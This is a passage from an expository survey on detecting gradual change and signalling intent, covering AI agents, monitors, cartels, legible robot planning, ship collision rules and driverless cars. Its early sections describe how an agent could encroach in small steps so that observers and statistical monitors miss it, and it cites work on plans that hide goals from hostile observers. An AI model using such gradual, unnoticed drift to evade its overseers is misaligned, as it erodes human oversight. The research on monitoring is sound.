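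But a total can also hide a change. If B averages ten independent measurements into one score, and only one of them is changing, the evidence per reading falls to a tenth. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports an example from comparing models before and after changes such as fine-tuning (further training on selected examples). The models' tendencies had shifted only on particular dimensions, and a single overall score would not have shown the shift.

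A's small moves can go unnoticed even when A isn't hiding anything. An honest agent can avoid these weaknesses by making a single large turn, as the navigation rules tell ships to do. But an agent that wants to encroach unnoticed can exploit them all.

### Tests on AI agents

A limited search of preprints from June 2025 onwards found no measurement of one AI agent failing to notice another's gradual change. The closest result, from *The Boiling Frog Threshold* (2026), concerns agents monitoring themselves. The agents had learned by trial and error (reinforcement learning), and their sensors slowly became corrupted. Each agent had a world model, which had learned to predict what the agent would sense next, and a detector that watched for unusual prediction errors. Drift below a sharp threshold went undetected. The threshold depended on the size of the model's normal errors, the detector's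 sensitivity and the environment. Every type of detector missed drift that swung back and forth in a regular cycle. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the agent lost control before any detector fired, so detecting the drift later would not have helped.

Language-model agents have also missed changes, though these changes were not known to be gradual. In *AdaExploreBench* (2026), agents explored an environment, described how it worked, and described it again after it had changed. The two descriptions were identical in 36.3% of the eligible episodes. The figure for GPT-6-Luna was 65.6%. *AdaExploreBench* attributes this to agents settling early on a description that is mostly correct but incomplete, then missing changes in whatever they left out.

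*AgentPerturb* (2026) looked at 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed with altered instructions, context or tool outputs after succeeding with the originals. In 27 of them, the model's output never mentioned that anything might be wrong. In 13, its first visible error was to accept a corrupted value and use it in later work. These were all failed runs, so they don't show how often the model detects an alteration and recovers.

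Monitors that watch a model from outside have also had trouble detecting changes. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested statistical monitors on sessions with GPT-4o-mini and Llama-4 Scout. None could flag the changes that the experimenters had imposed without also raising false alarms when task difficulty stayed constant. In one replay, the measures of reply quality rose while accuracy fell, because the failing model's replies became more alike and stayed coherent. More readings would not have helped, since the monitors were tracking the wrong thing. Both models are old, and newer ones may fail differently.

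An agent can adapt quickly when its partner changes suddenly. *CooT* (2025) trained an agent to play Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, with simulated partners, then swapped the partner for one with different habits. The agent took 3.67 episodes on average, and never more than six, to play as well as could be expected with the new partner. But the change happened all at once. A partner that changed its habits a little in each episode would be a closer test of whether agents miss small changes.

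### When acting more often destroys cooperation

If B suspects that A is taking more than its share, B can retaliate. When each can see exactly what the other does, this works better if both can act more often, because a cheat gains less before the other responds. *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, 1991) showed that this can fail when they see only noisy signals. The paper separated three changes that have the same effect under perfect observation: making the partners more patient, letting them act more often, and giving them information sooner. With noisy signals, more patience still helps cooperation, but when the partners are already very patient, acting more often or learning sooner makes cooperation harder.

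*Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production* (Sannikov and Skrzypacz, 2007) identifies conditions under which cooperation disappears. Two firms sell the same product and would both profit by holding back output. Neither sees what the other produces, only a market price that depends on their total output and on chance. If the price falls below a cutoff, each suspects the other of overproducing and they start a price war. These wars sometimes start by mistake, but the firms accept this because each would cheat without the threat.

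Suppose the firms set output once a week, and cheating lowers that week's average price by one standard deviation. To deter cheating, the firms must make it raise the chance of a price war by five percentage points. A cutoff 2.6 standard deviations below the normal price does this, but it also starts a war by mistake about once in four years.

If the firms instead set output a hundred times a week, cheating for one period earns a hundredth as much, so a 0.05-point rise in the chance of war is enough to deter it. But the average price over each period is ten times noisier, so cheating moves it by only a tenth of a standard deviation. The cutoff that provides this deterrent is about 3 standard deviations below normal. A false alarm is less likely in any one period, but with a hundred periods a week, the firms go to war by mistake about once every eight weeks. As the periods get shorter still,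 mistaken wars become so frequent that they cancel the whole benefit of cooperating.

Sannikov and Skrzypacz explain why the firms can't solve this problem by letting the evidence build up before they react, as Page's test does. A rival can adjust its behavior to the evidence so far, whereas a robot with a worn wheel doesn't adjust its drift to B's running total. If the firms agree to look only at the average price over two periods, each still sees the first period's price and can respond to it. After a high price, a firm can overproduce in the second period with little risk of a price war. After a low price, both firms will cut back to avoid a war, so a firm that overproduced in the first period shares the cost of repairing the damage with the other. Each firm therefore has more reason to cheat at the start.

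The result requires that information arrive continuously, without sudden revealing events, that the firms can react quickly, and that the signal reflect only their combined output. It then holds even if the firms take turns producing more or pay each other compensation. It also applies to partners in a team who can see only their joint results.

If cheating sometimes produces a sudden, distinct signal, the partners can punish only when they see that signal, and some cooperation survives however often they act. Sannikov and Skrzypacz also describe a real cartel of companies that produced the amino acid lysine. The cartel first tried to police itself by watching the market price, but this failed. It then had a trade association collect each company's sales figures once a month. This information came more slowly, but the companies could see from it who had oversold.

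Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo (2019), in *Frequency of Interaction, Communication and Collusion*, tested the theory on students playing the two firms. Each chose to produce 3 or 4 units and saw only a noisy price. Depending on the version, they could change their output every period, every second period or every third. The researchers chose the payoffs so that, in theory, rational players could sustain cooperation only when they could change output every second period.

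The students cooperated only 23 to 28% of the time, with no significant difference between the versions. Bigoni and colleagues then let new pairs chat for two minutes before each game. Cooperation rose to between 66 and 74%, including in the versions where the theory ruled it out. The initial spell of cooperation lasted 5.9 periods on average in the middle version, against 2.9 when players could change output every period and 3.1 when they could change it every third. But games in the middle version happened to run longer. Once the researchers allowed for this, the initial spell was no longer significantly longer than in the fastest version, though the average rate of cooperation was significantly higher in the middle version than in either of the others. These results give the theory some support, but talking beforehand affected cooperation far more than the frequency of moves did.

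The chats suggest that some players understood the danger of reacting to noise. When players could change output every period, 18.5% of conversations included a request or promise to let a bad price pass and wait for more evidence, compared with 4.8% when they could change it only every third period. In the faster game, pairs that talked about waiting kept cooperating longer.

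## Choosing moves that reveal the goal

A makes B's task much easier if it chooses moves that reveal its goal, as it does when it starts out diagonally. Whether that detour is worthwhile depends on how sure B needs to be before it acts.

The table compares three routes using the earlier formula for B's belief, with ten units to the metre. On the middle route, A moves half a metre to the right over the first metre and then heads straight for the shelf. The last two columns show how far down the floor A has got when B becomes 75% and 90% sure.

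| A's sideways move in the first metre | Extra distance | B is 75% sure after | B is 90% sure after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm (the direct route) | none | 3.6 m | 5.3 m |
| 50 cm | 8 cm | 1.0 m | 4.0 m |
| 1 m | 36 cm | 0.5 m | 1.0 m |

B loses time if it hasn't chosen a shelf by the time A has gone three metres. If B acts once it is 75% sure, the half-metre turn is enough, and the full-metre turn wastes 28 centimetres. If B waits until it is 90% sure, the half-metre turn leaves it idle while A drives another metre. A should then turn the full metre, as long as B's time is worth about as much as A's. So A needs to know something about B to choose well.

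### A reward for revealing actions

A planning program can make such comparisons automatically if its objective includes the observer's belief. Persiani and Hellström score a plan by how close it brings the observer to certainty about the true goal, averaged over every initial stretch of the plan. A designer can give the shorter stretches more weight. Persiani and Hellström also needed a term for efficiency, to keep the planner from choosing legible plans no matter how inefficient they were.

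Faria, Melo and Paiva (2022), in *Guess what I’m doing*, apply the idea to a Markov decision problem (MDP), the standard model of an agent that acts step by step and collects a reward for each step. They call their version a *policy-legible Markov decision problem*, or PoLMDP. An agent with goal n earns this reward for taking action a in situation x:

r(x, a) = exp(β · Qₙ(x, a)) / Σ exp(β · Qₘ(x, a))

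Q and β mean the same as in B's formula, but here the sum runs over the possible goals m rather than the possible actions. An action therefore scores higher the better it suits the true goal compared with the other goals. A's first metre scores 0.55 on the direct route and 0.90 on the diagonal.

This reward replaces the reward for doing the task. A still has a reason to go to its shelf, because no other place reveals its goal better. The left-hand shelf can never be more than two metres farther from A than the right-hand one, and the difference is exactly two metres when A is at the right-hand shelf.

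PoLMDP assumes that the observer has the same list of goals as the agent, considers them equally probable, and values each action as the agent does. It also assumes that the observer judges each step separately, without remembering the earlier ones. The method needs no assumptions about the observer's actions, because the observer only watches.

Leaving out memory makes planning much faster. In simulated mazes, Faria and colleagues compared PoLMDP with an earlier method by Miura and colleagues, which tracks the observer's belief from step to step. Given two hours per problem, the earlier method failed on 40 to 60% of problems in most tests, while PoLMDP never failed. The two methods produced about equally legible routes when the researchers varied the number of goals.

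The lack of memory may also explain why legible behaviour helped in only one of two conditions tested by Faria and colleagues. They showed examples of an agent's moves to a program that had to work out which of six goals the agent was pursuing. When the examples came from unrelated places in the maze, the program was right about 80% of the time after five examples from a legible agent, and needed seven from an efficient agent to do as well. But when the examples formed one continuous route, as they do for B, legible behaviour gave no significant advantage.

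People did benefit when they watched continuous routes. Faria and colleagues showed 150 online volunteers videos of a robot moving through a maze towards one of six coloured areas. Volunteers could stop a video at any point and guess the robot's destination. Those who watched the PoLMDP robot guessed correctly 85% of the time, against 70% for those who watched an efficient one. They also took less time, averaging 15.7 seconds against 18.2, but the researchers recorded each wrong guess as taking the full length of the video, so part of this difference reflects accuracy.

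### A leader who knows and a follower who doesn't

Faria, Melo and Paiva (2025), in *Teammates, Am I Clear?*, extended PoLMDP to teams of simulated agents. All the agents first learn together to do the task efficiently. The legible agents then learn PoLMDP policies while their teammates keep acting as they first learned to. The method therefore assumes that teammates act efficiently and don't change their habits, but it doesn't require them to be legible.

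Each team in the experiments had two members. The leader knew the order of the targets, and the follower had to infer the next target from the leader's movements using Bayes' rule. The researchers compared teams that had a PoLMDP leader with teams that had an efficient leader. The follower was an efficient agent in both.

In the foraging task, the team had to collect six food items from a square grid, and neither agent could pick one up alone. The researchers ran 250 simulations per condition on each of seven grids, from 5×5 to 20×20, with the same layouts and target orders for both kinds of leader. Followers of a legible leader identified each item on average half a step to one step sooner on grids up to 8×8, and about 8 to 17 steps sooner on the three larger grids. A larger grid offers more routes to each item, so a leader is more likely to find one that rules out the other items.

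Teams with a legible leader also finished in significantly fewer steps on five of the seven grids. The exceptions were the 5×5 and 8×8 grids, where they averaged 38 steps against 39 and 54 against 55, respectively.

The paper reports a significant gain in inference on every grid, but its p-value for the 5×5 grid is 0.08, above the usual cutoff of 0.05. This may be a misprint, because the test statistic printed beside it, with 249 valid runs per condition, corresponds to a p-value of about 0.008.

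In the pursuit task, two hunters had to catch seven prey in an order that only the leader knew. Each condition had 200 runs on each of three grids. On the 10×10 grid, teams with a legible leader took about 90 steps to catch all the prey, and the other teams took about 113. A legible leader didn't help on the larger grids, where both kinds of team took about 135 steps (15×15) and about 315 steps (20×20).

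Followers of a legible leader identified each prey about 1 to 2.5 steps sooner on the two smaller grids, but no sooner on the largest, where followers of either kind of leader needed about 41 steps. On the 15×15 grid, the team caught the prey no faster even though followers identified them sooner. Faria and colleagues suggest that an efficient leader's direct approach gives the prey less time to cluster, which makes up for its less legible moves.

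In both tasks, the leader's reward was based on a largely accurate assumption about how the follower inferred goals, which made the test favourable. A follower from another maker might expect different behaviour from its leader, and the experiments don't show how much of the gain would remain.

### A bonus on top of the task

*Active Legibility in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) adds a legibility bonus to the task reward. In its multi-agent active legibility framework (MAAL), each agent estimates its teammates' goals and what they think its own goal is. After every action, the agent receives a bonus proportional to how much closer the action brought its teammates' belief about its goal to the truth.

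MAAL would give A a large bonus for the first diagonal metre, which raises B's confidence in A's goal from 50% to 90%. It would give very little for the next metre straight ahead, which raises that confidence only to 92%. PoLMDP would give a reward of 0.90 for the first metre and 0.92 for the second. MAAL therefore gives A less reason to keep exaggerating once B has understood.

MAAL assumes more about teammates than PoLMDP does. It assumes that they are trying to infer A's goal, starting with equal probabilities for all possible goals, and that A can estimate what they have concluded. If the agents train together under central control, A can ask them. Otherwise, it has to judge from their actions whether they have understood. Every agent earns the same kind of bonus, so each expects to interpret the others' actions and to have its own interpreted.

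An agent could try to collect a bonus like this repeatedly by going in circles, making its goal clear and then obscuring it. Liu and colleagues argue that this gains nothing if teammates' belief depends only on where the agent is, because a loop that returns to its starting point loses as much bonus as it earns. The gains and losses cancel exactly only if the agent values later rewards as much as earlier ones. If each step's delay takes 10% off a reward, raising B's certainty now and lowering it on the next step leaves A with a tenth of the bonus. In Liu and colleagues' maze experiment, each move reduced the agent's reward by 0.1, which would have outweighed such a small gain.

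That experiment again had a leader and a follower, in a 10×16 maze with four exits. Both had to reach the right exit, which only the leader knew. After 250,000 practice games, MAAL combined with Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning, scored 0.89. Q-learning alone, the best of five conventional methods, scored 0.54. A large enough legibility bonus raised the share of games in which followers correctly predicted the exit from less than 70% to nearly all, and cut the time they took to do so from nearly half the trip to about a quarter.

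The team scored best when the legibility bonus had a weight of 0.01. At a weight of 0.1, followers predicted the exit even better, but the team's score fell considerably. Liu and colleagues think the agents were putting too much effort into expressing their intentions and too little into finishing the task.

MAAL helped less with other learning methods. The bonus raised the success rate from 15% to 20% with SARSA and by 10 percentage points with a deep Q-network. Both combinations still scored below zero, worse than ordinary Q-learning. These comparisons are better evidence about legibility than the gap between 0.89 and 0.54, because only the bonus differs. A MAAL agent also has a goal-inference component, which may account for some of that gap.

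In another test, three agents moved among six landmarks. The first knew which landmark was the target, the second could watch only the first, and the third could watch only the second. Higher scores were better. The best MAAL version scored −1.39, and the weakest scored −1.88, the same as the best conventional method.

Liu and colleagues designed both environments to bring out the value of legibility, and they note that they don't know how MAAL would perform elsewhere. In the maze, the leader and follower learned together, and the follower found out the true exit after every game, so some of what it learned may have been this particular leader's habits. Pairing it with a separately trained leader would show how much.

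### Clear first, then direct

An agent can also save distance by signalling only when its intention is in doubt. In *On Legible and Predictable Robot Navigation in Multi-Agent Environments*, Bastarache, Nielsen and Smith built a planner that does this for a robot meeting someone head-on. The other party needs to know which side the robot will pass on, so the planner treats passing on the left, passing on the right and colliding as the possible goals.

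At every moment, the planner compares the probabilities an observer would assign to a pass on the left and a pass on the right. When these are equal, it chooses almost entirely for legibility. As the gap grows, it gives more weight to predictability, and once the gap reaches 50 percentage points, it chooses for predictability alone. A's half-metre turn fits this rule, since A straightens out when B assigns a probability of 75% to one shelf and 25% to the other, a gap of 50 points.

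Bastarache and colleagues tested the planner on simulated agents. In 100 encounters that began on a collision course, the robot moved aside early. On average, it travelled 25 centimetres more than the straight path and came no closer than 36 centimetres to the other agent. Two planners based on deep reinforcement learning moved aside only slightly at first and had to swerve late. They travelled 27 and 28 centimetres extra and came closer, to 21 and 28 centimetres. Moving early was therefore safer and slightly shorter than swerving late. A planner called ORCA took the shortest routes, adding only 9 centimetres, but it passed within 6 centimetres of the other agent.

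In another 100 encounters, where the two were already going to miss each other, the switching planner added 9 centimetres and a rival planner that kept trying to signal which side it would pass on added 14. These differences are small, and the other agents were simulated too, so the experiment doesn't show that people would understand the robot sooner.

### Who else is watching

A legible move reveals the goal to everyone who can see it. If a rival company's robot is trying to get to A's shelf first, it can learn where to go from A's swerve. *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments* (2018) treats revealing a goal and hiding it as opposite versions of the same planning problem. A plan is *j-legible* if it leaves the observer with at most j possible goals at the end, and *k-ambiguous* if it leaves at least k.

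*Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously* (2019) looks for a single plan that does both. The designer sets one limit for a friendly observer and another for a hostile one, and the program tracks what each would believe. With two shelves, A would want to leave B with one possibility and the rival with two. This can work only if B and the rival see different things or interpret them differently. Otherwise, A has to inform both of them or neither. The rival might, for example, be watching through the camera on the right-hand wall, which barely registers sideways movement.

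The pursuit experiment doesn't show how much an opponent can gain from the signal, because its prey kept as far as possible from the hunters and never tried to work out which prey was the next target. Faria and colleagues suggest that hunters could move legibly while the prey are spread out and directly once the prey start to cluster, but they leave this for future work.

A legible move can also fail with a friendly observer if A is wrong about how that observer thinks. The figures in the table assume that B expects A to steer tightly. If B expects A to steer loosely and uses one unit to the metre, the full-metre swerve makes B 75% sure after 8.7 metres instead of 8.9. B has to choose well before then, so the extra 36 centimetres A drives don't help.

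The signal may even point to the wrong goal. Faria and colleagues describe an earlier experiment of theirs in which a robot served cups of water to groups of three people who didn't know the serving order. The groups worked better with the robot when it moved legibly than when it moved efficiently, but to people in some positions, a legible movement towards one person seemed aimed at another. The researchers then made a version of legible movement that accounted for all three viewpoints, and people in an online study predicted the robot's targets better.

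### One decisive step or many small ones

A has to move a metre to the right whichever route it takes. On the direct route, it spreads this move over ten metres, and B becomes 90% sure after 5.3 metres. If A instead makes the whole move in the first metre, B becomes 90% sure 4.3 metres earlier.

An early, distinct step helps even more if B measures only each new sideways step, with a typical error of 10 centimetres. One 25-centimetre step then gives B an average of 3.1 units of evidence, about the same as the 3.0 units from six 10-centimetre steps, but takes A only 25 centimetres off its line instead of 60.

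A single step is also easier to miss. If B misses one reading in ten, it has a 10% chance of missing that step entirely. With six small steps, B loses a tenth of the evidence on average and almost never all of it. The risk is much smaller if B tracks A's position.

The most decisive step is one that removes an option altogether. *Planning for Signaling in Low-Trust Environments* (Rani, Caglar and Sreedharan, 2026) gives the example of a cleaning robot whose owner suspects that it might steal valuables from one of the rooms. A promise not to steal is unlikely to help, but the robot could close the door to that room early on. If it has no way of opening the door again, it can't get in, whatever it intends. The paper calls this *preemptive commitment*.

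In their alternative, *legible avoidance*, the robot takes many small steps and at each one prefers the action that would be least useful to a thief, as long as it still does its own job well enough. With both strategies, the owner learns what the robot is not trying to do, so they can work even if the owner has never thought of the robot's real goal.

Commitment took less than 50 milliseconds to plan in every test, while avoidance took between 0.1 and 24 seconds. But commitment isn't possible if the robot can always get back to the valuables, because then no early step will rule out a theft.

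Rani and colleagues asked 30 online volunteers to guard a valuable item while a robot of unknown intent moved around a simple grid. Each volunteer saw three robots, each in a different setting, and could stop any of them. One robot committed itself, one kept its distance and one took the most efficient route. Eight people stopped the committing robot, four stopped the efficient one and two stopped the one that kept its distance. These numbers are small, and the paper gives no statistical test for them. On a seven-point scale, people rated the committing robot's intention to do damage at 2.5 on average, compared with 1.4 for the robot that kept its distance. Their overall trust in the three robots did not differ significantly.

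Rani and colleagues think people stopped the committing robot because it had to approach the valuable item before putting it out of reach. Until the robot closed the door, it moved like a thief. The study didn't include a robot that could shut the door from a distance, so it can't separate people's reaction to the commitment from their reaction to the approach.

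## Ships and cars: rules and habits for making a manoeuvre visible

At sea, the law favours one large manoeuvre over a series of small ones. Rule 8(b) of the 1972 International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea (COLREGs) covers any change of course or speed made to avoid a collision. If circumstances allow, the change must be "large enough to be readily apparent to another vessel observing visually or by radar". Ships should also avoid "a succession of small alterations".

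Other rules determine which ship moves. When two ships' paths cross, the one that has the other on its right must give way. The other is the *stand-on* ship and must keep its course and speed. It may act once the give-way ship is clearly not doing what it should, and it must act once the give-way ship can no longer prevent a collision alone. The stand-on ship's officer therefore watches for a manoeuvre. If the give-way ship's turn is too slight to notice, the officer may decide that the ship isn't turning and make a conflicting turn.

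The rule can require a bigger turn than safety does. A ship doing 20 knots covers six nautical miles in 18 minutes, so a turn of about 10 degrees moves it a mile sideways in that time. With only six minutes left, it would need to turn 30 degrees. A ship that acts early could therefore pass safely after a turn that the other ship might miss. The rule makes it turn further to inform the other ship, just as robot A starts diagonally to inform its observer.

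### What the other ship can see

An officer watching by eye checks the other ship's bearing, the direction in which it lies. If the bearing stays the same while the distance shrinks, the ships are on course to collide. At night the officer also sees coloured sidelights, red on a ship's left side and green on its right, and can see a change of colour without measuring anything. According to *COLREG 2*, a Swedish report on collision-avoidance software (Weber, Sanchez-Heres and Sjöblom, 2023), a standard guide to the rules advises the ship that must give way to turn far enough to show the other ship a different sidelight.

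A tracking radar works out another ship's course from a series of positions, so its estimate lags behind a turn. It then uses both ships' courses to predict how close they will pass. The international standard requires this prediction to be accurate to within 0.3 nautical miles 95% of the time, but allows much larger errors while the other ship is manoeuvring. Many ships also broadcast their position, course and speed by radio, but this information can arrive late too. Weber and colleagues warn that small course changes may not show up by either method, depending on the distance and the angle of view.

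Radar on a small boat can be much less precise. Eriksen, Breivik and colleagues (2019), in *The Branching-Course MPC Algorithm for Maritime Collision Avoidance*, tested an 8-metre self-steering boat in a Norwegian fjord in October 2017. In most runs, it used radar to track a 12-metre boat that an autopilot held on a straight course at 5 knots. The estimate of that boat's course often swung by more than 20 degrees, and in one run by up to 40, so a real turn of 10 degrees would have been hard to detect. A slow boat's course is difficult to estimate because the boat moves little between readings.

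### The Andrea Doria and the Stockholm

On the night of 25 July 1956, the Italian liner Andrea Doria was heading west towards New York in fog at about 22 knots. The Swedish liner Stockholm was heading east at about 18 knots. Each ship had the other on radar. The Doria's officers said afterwards that the Stockholm had been slightly to their right, so they expected the ships to pass right side to right side. The officer on the Stockholm's bridge said that the Doria had been slightly to his left, so he expected them to pass left side to left side.

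With the ships about three and a half miles apart, the Doria's captain turned 4 degrees to the left to widen the gap. When the Stockholm's officer saw the Doria's lights, he turned right to widen the gap he expected. The Doria then turned hard left, and the Stockholm's bow struck its right side in a collision that killed 51 people.

The Stockholm's officer had little chance of detecting the 4-degree turn. The ships were closing at about 40 knots and had a little over five minutes left. In that time, such a turn moves a 22-knot ship about 0.13 nautical miles sideways, which is less than half the error allowed by the radar standard that Weber and colleagues cite. Officers in 1956 also had to plot radar positions by hand. A 30-degree turn would have moved the Doria about one nautical mile sideways in the same time.

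It is much less clear that the faint turn caused the collision. The two ships' officers already expected to pass on different sides, and their accounts of the radar bearings are hard to reconcile. Critics of the Doria point to its speed in fog, its officers' failure to plot the Stockholm's positions, and its turns to the left, since ships meeting head-on normally turn right. Others think the Stockholm's officer misread the range setting on his radar and believed the Doria was farther away than it was. The owners settled before a court could decide how to divide the blame. The small turn was at most a missed chance to reveal the disagreement in time to resolve it.

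### Putting numbers on the rule

Rule 8(b) doesn't specify how many degrees are enough, so anyone writing software for an unmanned ship has to choose a figure. Heistand and Payne chose one in *An approach to establishing evaluation criteria for unmanned surface vessel manoeuvres* to grade such software. They give full marks for a first course change of 30 degrees or more, and proportionally fewer for a smaller one. In practice, 30 degrees is often taken as the minimum for a visible turn, though they also cite 35 from case law. For speed, they require a change of 5 knots for full marks, because an observer would struggle to detect a smaller change from the ship's bow wave and wake.

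The score also penalises repeated changes. For n changes of course, the mark is

max(cos(n/6), 0)

so a ship gets 0.99 for one change, 0.67 for five and nothing for ten. It loses further marks for time spent switching between courses or speeds.

Heistand and Payne illustrate the score with two simulated crossings. In the first, the give-way ship turned back and forth and changed speed several times before passing behind the other ship, and scored 0.74 overall. In the second, it made one obvious turn, kept its speed and scored 0.99. The ships' closest distances were almost the same, at 1.89 and 1.97 nautical miles, so most of the difference in score came from how the give-way ship manoeuvred.

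The printed formula can't have produced the 0.99, because under it a ship that keeps its speed gets no marks for speed change and can score at most 12 out of 13, or 0.92. Presumably the calculation made an exception for a ship that didn't need to change speed.

The overall score also penalises a faint turn only slightly. A ship that makes a single 10-degree turn and does everything else perfectly loses two-thirds of one mark out of 13, which lowers its total by only 0.05. A developer would have to check the separate mark for course change to notice the problem. The score is for comparing versions of a program, and Heistand and Payne do not set a pass mark. They also did not test whether officers found the higher-scoring manoeuvres easier to read.

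### Planners that avoid faint manoeuvres

A planner has to consider how visible a manoeuvre will be before the ship moves. Many planners choose the route with the lowest total penalty, and their penalty for turning can work against the rule. Suppose the penalty for a turn is the square of its angle. One 30-degree turn then adds 900, while six 5-degree turns add only 150, so the planner chooses the succession of small alterations. If the penalty is the square root of the angle, the single turn adds 5.5 and the six small ones add 13.4, so the planner chooses the single turn.

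*Hybrid Collision Avoidance for ASVs Compliant with COLREGs Rules 8 and 13–17* (Eriksen, Bitar and colleagues, 2019) describes a planner that applies a separate nonlinear penalty to changes of course and speed, favouring changes that other vessels can readily observe. The planner multiplies this penalty by four when the boat is the stand-on vessel to another, but the boat can still manoeuvre if a third vessel requires it to.

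The boat in the Norwegian fjord used a different kind of penalty, which discouraged changes of manoeuvre. Its software made a new plan every five seconds, but it switched to a new manoeuvre only if that manoeuvre was better by 4,200 units. This equalled the penalty for spending seven seconds at the edge of a safety zone that reached 150 metres ahead of the other boat. The penalty for switching reduced the effect of noisy radar estimates on the boat's course. But it was the same for small and large changes, so it did not prevent a single, barely noticeable turn.

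The boat avoided a collision in all seven runs and never came closer than 101 metres. Its path was mostly smooth, with some wobbling in the run where the course estimates swung by 40 degrees. Eriksen and colleagues think that a heavier penalty for changing plans might have prevented the wobbling.

In one head-on run, the boat turned left, although the rules call for a right turn. The researchers considered the turn large enough for other vessels to see. If the other boat had turned right as the rules require, the two would have made the same pair of turns as the Doria and the Stockholm, but it was on autopilot and held its course. The trials show that the planner coped with a noisy radar. Because the other boat was on autopilot, they don't show whether anyone on another vessel could have told what the boat was about to do.

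### Ships with different settings

Weber and colleagues simulated encounters between two ships that both steer themselves. They mainly used AIM, a program from Wärtsilä that suggests manoeuvres to a ship's officers. For these tests, they let AIM carry out its suggestions, although it was not yet intended for that use. AIM reacts when another ship is due to enter a safety zone around its own ship within a set time.

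Changing these settings changed what the ships did. The researchers tried reaction times of 18, 12, 6 and 3 minutes before the closest approach. A later start sometimes led AIM to suggest a different type of manoeuvre instead of the sharper turn one might expect.

In some crossings, AIM turned the give-way ship too little to point it behind the stand-on ship, so the stand-on ship might not have recognised that it was giving way. AIM only had to keep the stand-on ship out of the give-way ship's safety zone. A second program, SHIPMAN, also had a rule for what the manoeuvre should look like, and avoided the problem by steering for a point behind the stand-on ship.

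In one crossing, both ships ran the same program, but each judged danger by a zone that the other didn't know about. The give-way ship's zone reached 0.37 nautical miles ahead, and the stand-on ship's reached one nautical mile. The give-way ship's software at first detected no danger, then wavered, and finally turned the ship right. Its new path cut into the stand-on ship's larger zone, so that ship also turned right, when it should have kept its course. The give-way ship then turned left, keeping the other just outside its own zone, and ended up chasing it.

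Weber and colleagues attribute part of the problem to AIM's lack of memory. Each time it recalculated, it started from its latest route and ignored the encounter that had led to it. It could therefore treat a ship in the middle of a turn as a new threat and respond with another turn. In one run, two ships did this to each other at nearly the same time, and the researchers saw a risk that the calculations would loop without finding a solution. They suggest that a ship might hold off while the other is turning faster than a set rate.

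The planner with the nonlinear cost has a partial remedy. It starts treating a vessel as an encounter when the vessel is due to pass within 900 metres in the next four and a half minutes. A small change in the predicted passing distance won't end the encounter, because that distance has to rise to 2,000 metres. The margin on time is much narrower, as the encounter also ends if the closest approach is more than 20 seconds past or more than four minutes and 50 seconds away. The planner can't reclassify a crossing as a head-on meeting without first treating the vessel as safe. It makes a new main plan only once a minute, partly to be more predictable, and a faster program handles emergencies. The planner avoided collisions in three simulated scenarios, but it had exact information about the other vessels, so these tests don't show how well the remedy works with noisy sensors.

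Weber and colleagues also ran the programs through three-ship encounters that human crews had handled in an earlier simulator study. The crews' tracks were orderly, while the programs' tracks were orderly with some settings and erratic with others, even in calm water with almost no sensor error. The researchers compared the tracks only by eye, and the crews in the earlier study could choose among AIM's suggestions and adapt them. The comparison suggests that people coordinated better than AIM did when it steered alone, but it doesn't measure by how much or show that the crews coordinated by reading each other's turns.

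### On the road, a small move can be the signal

Drivers often make the kind of small, successive changes that Rule 8(b) tells ships to avoid. When two drivers reach a junction together, one may let the car roll half a metre to see whether the other stays still. A driver who wants to change lanes may drift towards the line and wait for a gap to open. In both cases, the other driver's response determines the next move.

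This works partly because the cars are close together. A car ten metres away that rolls half a metre across another driver's view shifts by nearly 3 degrees in about a second. The Doria's 4-degree turn would have taken it 47 metres off its old line in a minute, which is a shift of only half a degree to an observer three miles ahead.

Ships also usually can't exchange several moves in the time available, as drivers can. In a study of Norwegian waters cited by Weber and colleagues, ships acted on average 18 to 20 minutes before their closest approach, though the times varied widely. If an officer needs several minutes to confirm that the other ship has turned, a series of tentative turns could use up all of that time.

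A driver who has rolled half a metre can brake and lose almost nothing. A ship responds slowly and may swing past its intended course after a large turn. To undo a turn, it has to make another, which the other ship's crew must then interpret.

Small moves work as signals only if the other party shares the habit. The New York Times reported in 2015 that one of Google's driverless test cars couldn't get through a four-way stop in 2009. It was waiting for the other cars to stop completely, but their drivers kept inching forward, and the software treated a moving car as one that hadn't yielded. By 2011, Google had programmed its own cars to edge forward at such junctions to show human drivers that they meant to go.

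Driverless cars can also misread each other. In a 2007 race organised by DARPA, the US military's research agency, cars built by MIT and Cornell collided at low speed. Engineers from both teams compared the logs and found that the software had trouble detecting slow-moving vehicles and failed to anticipate the other car's intent. Rolling forward slowly is of little use as a signal if the other car registers the moving vehicle as a fixed obstacle.

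Cars can also get stuck when both detect the roll. Suppose two identical driverless cars reach a junction at the same moment. Each waits two seconds, edges forward, sees the other doing the same, and stops. Both have read the signal correctly, but they will repeat this indefinitely because they always move together. If each instead randomly waits either one or two seconds, there is an even chance in every round that one will move first and the other will let it go. The chance that they are still stuck after five rounds is one in 32.

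## Small defections and small concessions in repeated dealings

The robots, ships and drivers described so far were mostly trying to keep out of each other's way. Partners who deal with each other repeatedly may also be tempted to take advantage of each other. If one cooperates slightly less than before, the other has to respond without knowing whether it was an accident, a test or the start of a betrayal.

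Suppose robots A and B share an aisle. On every shift, each either clears its bins out of the aisle, which takes time, or leaves them there. If both clear their bins, each gets 3 points. If neither does, each gets 1. If only one does, it gets 0 and the other gets 5. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which clearing the aisle counts as cooperating and leaving the bins counts as defecting. Whatever its partner does, a robot scores more on that shift by defecting, yet both score more if both cooperate than if both defect. If they expect to share the aisle for a long time, the points a robot would lose if its partner stopped cooperating can outweigh the points it would gain by defecting.

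### One misread move

*Tit-for-tat* is a simple rule for using that prospect: cooperate on the first shift, then copy whatever the partner did last. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that tit-for-tat beat far more elaborate rules in Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments of the late 1970s and early 1980s.

Now suppose both robots play tit-for-tat, and on the first shift B's camera mistakes a shadow for one of A's bins.

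| Shift | A | B | Points for A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cooperates | cooperates, but misreads A | 3 and 3 |
| 2 | cooperates | defects | 0 and 5 |
| 3 | defects | cooperates | 5 and 0 |
| 4 | cooperates | defects | 0 and 5 |

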